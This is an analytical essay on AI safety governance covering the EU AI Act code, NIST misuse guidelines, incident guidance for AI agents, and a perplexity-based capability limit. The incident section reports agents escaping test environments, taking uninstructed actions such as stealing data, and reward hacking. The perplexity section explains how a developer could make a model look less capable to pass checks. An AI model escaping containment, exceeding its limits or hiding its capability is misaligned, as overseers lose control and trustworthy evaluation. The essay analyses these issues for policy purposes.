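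Meta, which has not signed the code, must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, but the European Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The Commission has promised to concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

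Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers could eventually produce a common limit. If the AI Office decided that a factor of 3 was too lenient in the laboratory example, it could argue that the developer had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk. If that decision became public, other developers would have a good idea of the limit. But the office would be setting the limit case by case, after a developer had chosen a different one, and it would need experts able to challenge the developer's account of its tests.

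### NIST's guidelines on misuse

Working under President Biden's executive order, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST began writing guidelines for developers on the same kinds of risk. It released the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), in July 2024. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large model with broad uses that could also seriously threaten security or public safety, for example by helping non-experts make weapons.

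The draft set seven voluntary objectives. Developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, prevent theft of the model and measure the risk. They should have the risk under control before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and be appropriately open about what they find.

Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, sent comments in their own names. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues welcomed the draft but thought its scope unclear. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the definition's size test, though few if any seemed to pose serious risks. They suggested that NIST list some models that were probably covered, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some that were not, such as models that handle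 only images. They also wanted NIST to consider specialised biological design tools, which can be dangerous without being foundation models.

Their main objection concerned the decision to release a model, for which the draft relied on risk thresholds that combine the probability of harm with its severity. Schuett and colleagues argued that comparing a model's estimated risk with these thresholds should not settle the decision, and asked for guidance on capability thresholds as well. A developer can test whether a model guides a novice through a laboratory procedure, but can hardly measure the probability that someone will use it to start an epidemic next year. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to report certain information directly to the government and to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

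The second draft, published on 15 January 2025, took account of comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute added appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also adapted the advice for developers of open models and added material for other companies in the supply chain. None of the key changes it announced concerned thresholds or safety cases.

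The second draft also put more weight on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Under this measure, information that anyone can find in a library doesn't count as a danger of the model. But the result depends on the baseline. If a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task with ordinary resources, and each of ten successive models adds one percentage point to what the previous one made possible, each release looks like a small step, but after the tenth the novice has an 11% chance. A developer can account for the full increase by always comparing its model with the situation before any of the ten existed, though it may fairly object that withholding its own model will not remove the other nine.

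Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed in March 2025. As of early December 2026, NIST listed that draft among the centre's announcements, but no final version. The most likely reason is the change of government, because President Trump revoked the order behind the project five days after the second draft appeared. Work on the subject has continued, for instance in the November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, but that draft covers how to measure a danger, whereas AI 800-1 also advised developers on what to do about it before release.

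### When AI agents act outside their instructions

In October 2026, NIST's CAISSI, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents do something during training or testing that they were not told to do.

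The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent that steals data because this helps it finish its task has caused a control incident, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If a hacker tricks the agent into stealing the data, that is not primarily a control incident, because somebody directed the agent. The agencies also define near-misses, in which no such damage occurred but easily could have.

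The ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and stop them from communicating with each other through unintended channels. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. After an incident, they should strengthen the containment before resuming work, tell the affected parties, and notify the government.

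The text only partly supports reading the document as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The introduction mentions "these incidents" without naming a company, and grammatically the phrase refers to incidents that "might occur". The NSA's press release (2026) also names no incident and gives the growing use of the technology as the reason for the guidance. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) does make the connection, placing the guidance after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments.

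NIST had started work on AI incidents before then. The White House had asked for it in its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for that workshop, announced two projects, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction. Its examples of malfunction included made-up answers, flattery that encourages users' delusions, and "reward hacking", when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, but not agents escaping from a test. Five months later, the joint guidance was entirely about agents acting outside their limits. The summer's events therefore probably changed the focus and urgency of a project that NIST would have carried out anyway.

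Under the guidance, developers are to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, one developer may report an agent that briefly reached the internet while another records the same kind of event as a minor fault. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Replacing such guesses with a reliable count would require shared definitions and better monitoring.

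Companies also have reservations about compulsory reporting. At the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It also explained that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. The warning is reasonable, since a developer may not understand an incident within two days, but the EU's code allows for this with a short first report and fuller ones later.

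### OpenAI's proposal to measure progress by perplexity

Two leading developers have recently begun to discuss a common measure in public, outside any standards body. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity as the shared measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under their plan, developers would agree on a series of limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

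Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, in the description given by Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story. To calculate it, a tester takes a text of *n* words that the model has not seen and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

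If a model assigns the words of a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

The measure is useful here because it takes little compute and developers can track it during training, long before a release. It also changes smoothly, even among models that have mastered the usual benchmarks. Developers would have to use the same hidden text and allow for differences in how their models split words into pieces, but a technical committee could solve both problems.

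Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. This can make a model much better at hacking or laboratory planning without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to an agreed limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions, put its computing power into reinforcement learning, and keep building more dangerous systems.

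An average over ordinary text can also hide a large change in one subject. Suppose one word in 10,000 in a test depends on expert knowledge of viruses. If a new model raises the probability it gives those words from 1% to 50% and is otherwise unchanged, a perplexity of 4 falls only to about 3.998. A limit on overall perplexity would not catch that change, but a separate virology test might.

Gaming is a more serious problem here than with most benchmarks because developers would want to look less capable, which takes little skill. A developer could submit a version of its model that spreads its probabilities more evenly over the possible words. This would raise the perplexity, but the model would still rank the words in the same order and could do the same work. An inspector with access to the original model could detect this, so the measure would need independent inspection as well as a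 formula.

Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but they are weaker against using it as an early warning that triggers more specific tests. The AI Act already uses the number of computing operations in much this way, to decide which models need closer attention, although that number is also a poor guide to a model's particular abilities.

A detailed reply came within four days of the formal proposal, faster than any committee could have moved. But two companies cannot bind their competitors, and other developers, governments and the public have no recognised way to object. An agreement among competitors to slow their products down could also raise problems under competition law. Standards bodies developed open membership and fixed procedures partly to deal with such problems.

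### Why common thresholds are missing

Immature measurement, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for the lack of common thresholds. Trials of how much a model helps novices are slow and have wide margins of error, and nobody has a well-tested way to measure whether a model would escape human control. These problems would make a common threshold imprecise, but they do not explain why there is none. Legislators in Brussels and California chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as dividing lines although they knew that computing power was a crude guide to danger. Developers also set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks and base decisions on them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

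Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because a standard could publish the limit and the rules of a test while keeping the questions hidden, as AILuminate does with its prompts. Still, test details could help attackers, and developers have reasons to keep their results from competitors. The federal government has classified the hacking threshold in its testing framework.

Experts are scarce, and the EU's code has an exemption for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies don't use established security firms. But more people could probably do some of this work, particularly on containment, than the companies now employ for it. The chairs of the EU's code found enough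 expertise to write a detailed safety chapter in nine months, so a lack of people can't be the main reason that the chapter has no common tiers.

Commercial interest fits the pattern better, though this is hard to prove from the outside. Most of the leading Western developers signed a code that lets them choose their own tiers, and none of them would gain by accepting a fixed limit that its competitors could ignore. OpenAI's proposal is some evidence against the simplest version of this argument, because a company that wanted only freedom would not ask for limits, but a company could want a limit for everyone and still refuse to be the first to accept one.

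Some people think that companies and standards committees should not set these thresholds. How large a chance of an epidemic the public should accept in return for better medicines and cheaper software is a political question, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. That argument is sound, but governments have not set the thresholds either. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals to discuss before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no agreed thresholds. A government that sets a strict limit alone may fear losing developers to other countries, much as a developer fears losing customers. The lack of a binding agreement among competing companies and states is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the science.

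### Codes as preparation for formal standards

Supporters of codes and consortia can reply that it is too early to expect common limits. Under the AI Act, providers can rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. A later committee could build on the code, which already defines a safety framework, a risk tier and a model report, just as ETSI built on earlier work for its security specification. The Frontier Model Forum's reports could supply details of testing methods.

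Developers have also begun to organise their work in similar ways. At the Seoul summit, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The EU's code now requires a framework from its signatories, and California's SB 53 requires one from large developers by law. If enough frameworks define the dangerous tier for biological weapons in roughly the same way, a committee could write that definition into a standard without much argument. The AI Office is well placed to check whether they do, because it receives the signatories' frameworks and model reports.

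Agreement on procedure could also make a limit less likely. Once developers have built their compliance departments around tiers they choose themselves, they have a reason to defend that arrangement, and a committee that works by consensus may copy it. US regulators held back some of the electricity industry's "fill-in-the-blank" standards, but only after Congress gave them the power. In Europe, the Commission could prevent self-chosen tiers from becoming the standard by asking for common tiers in its first request for standards on these models.
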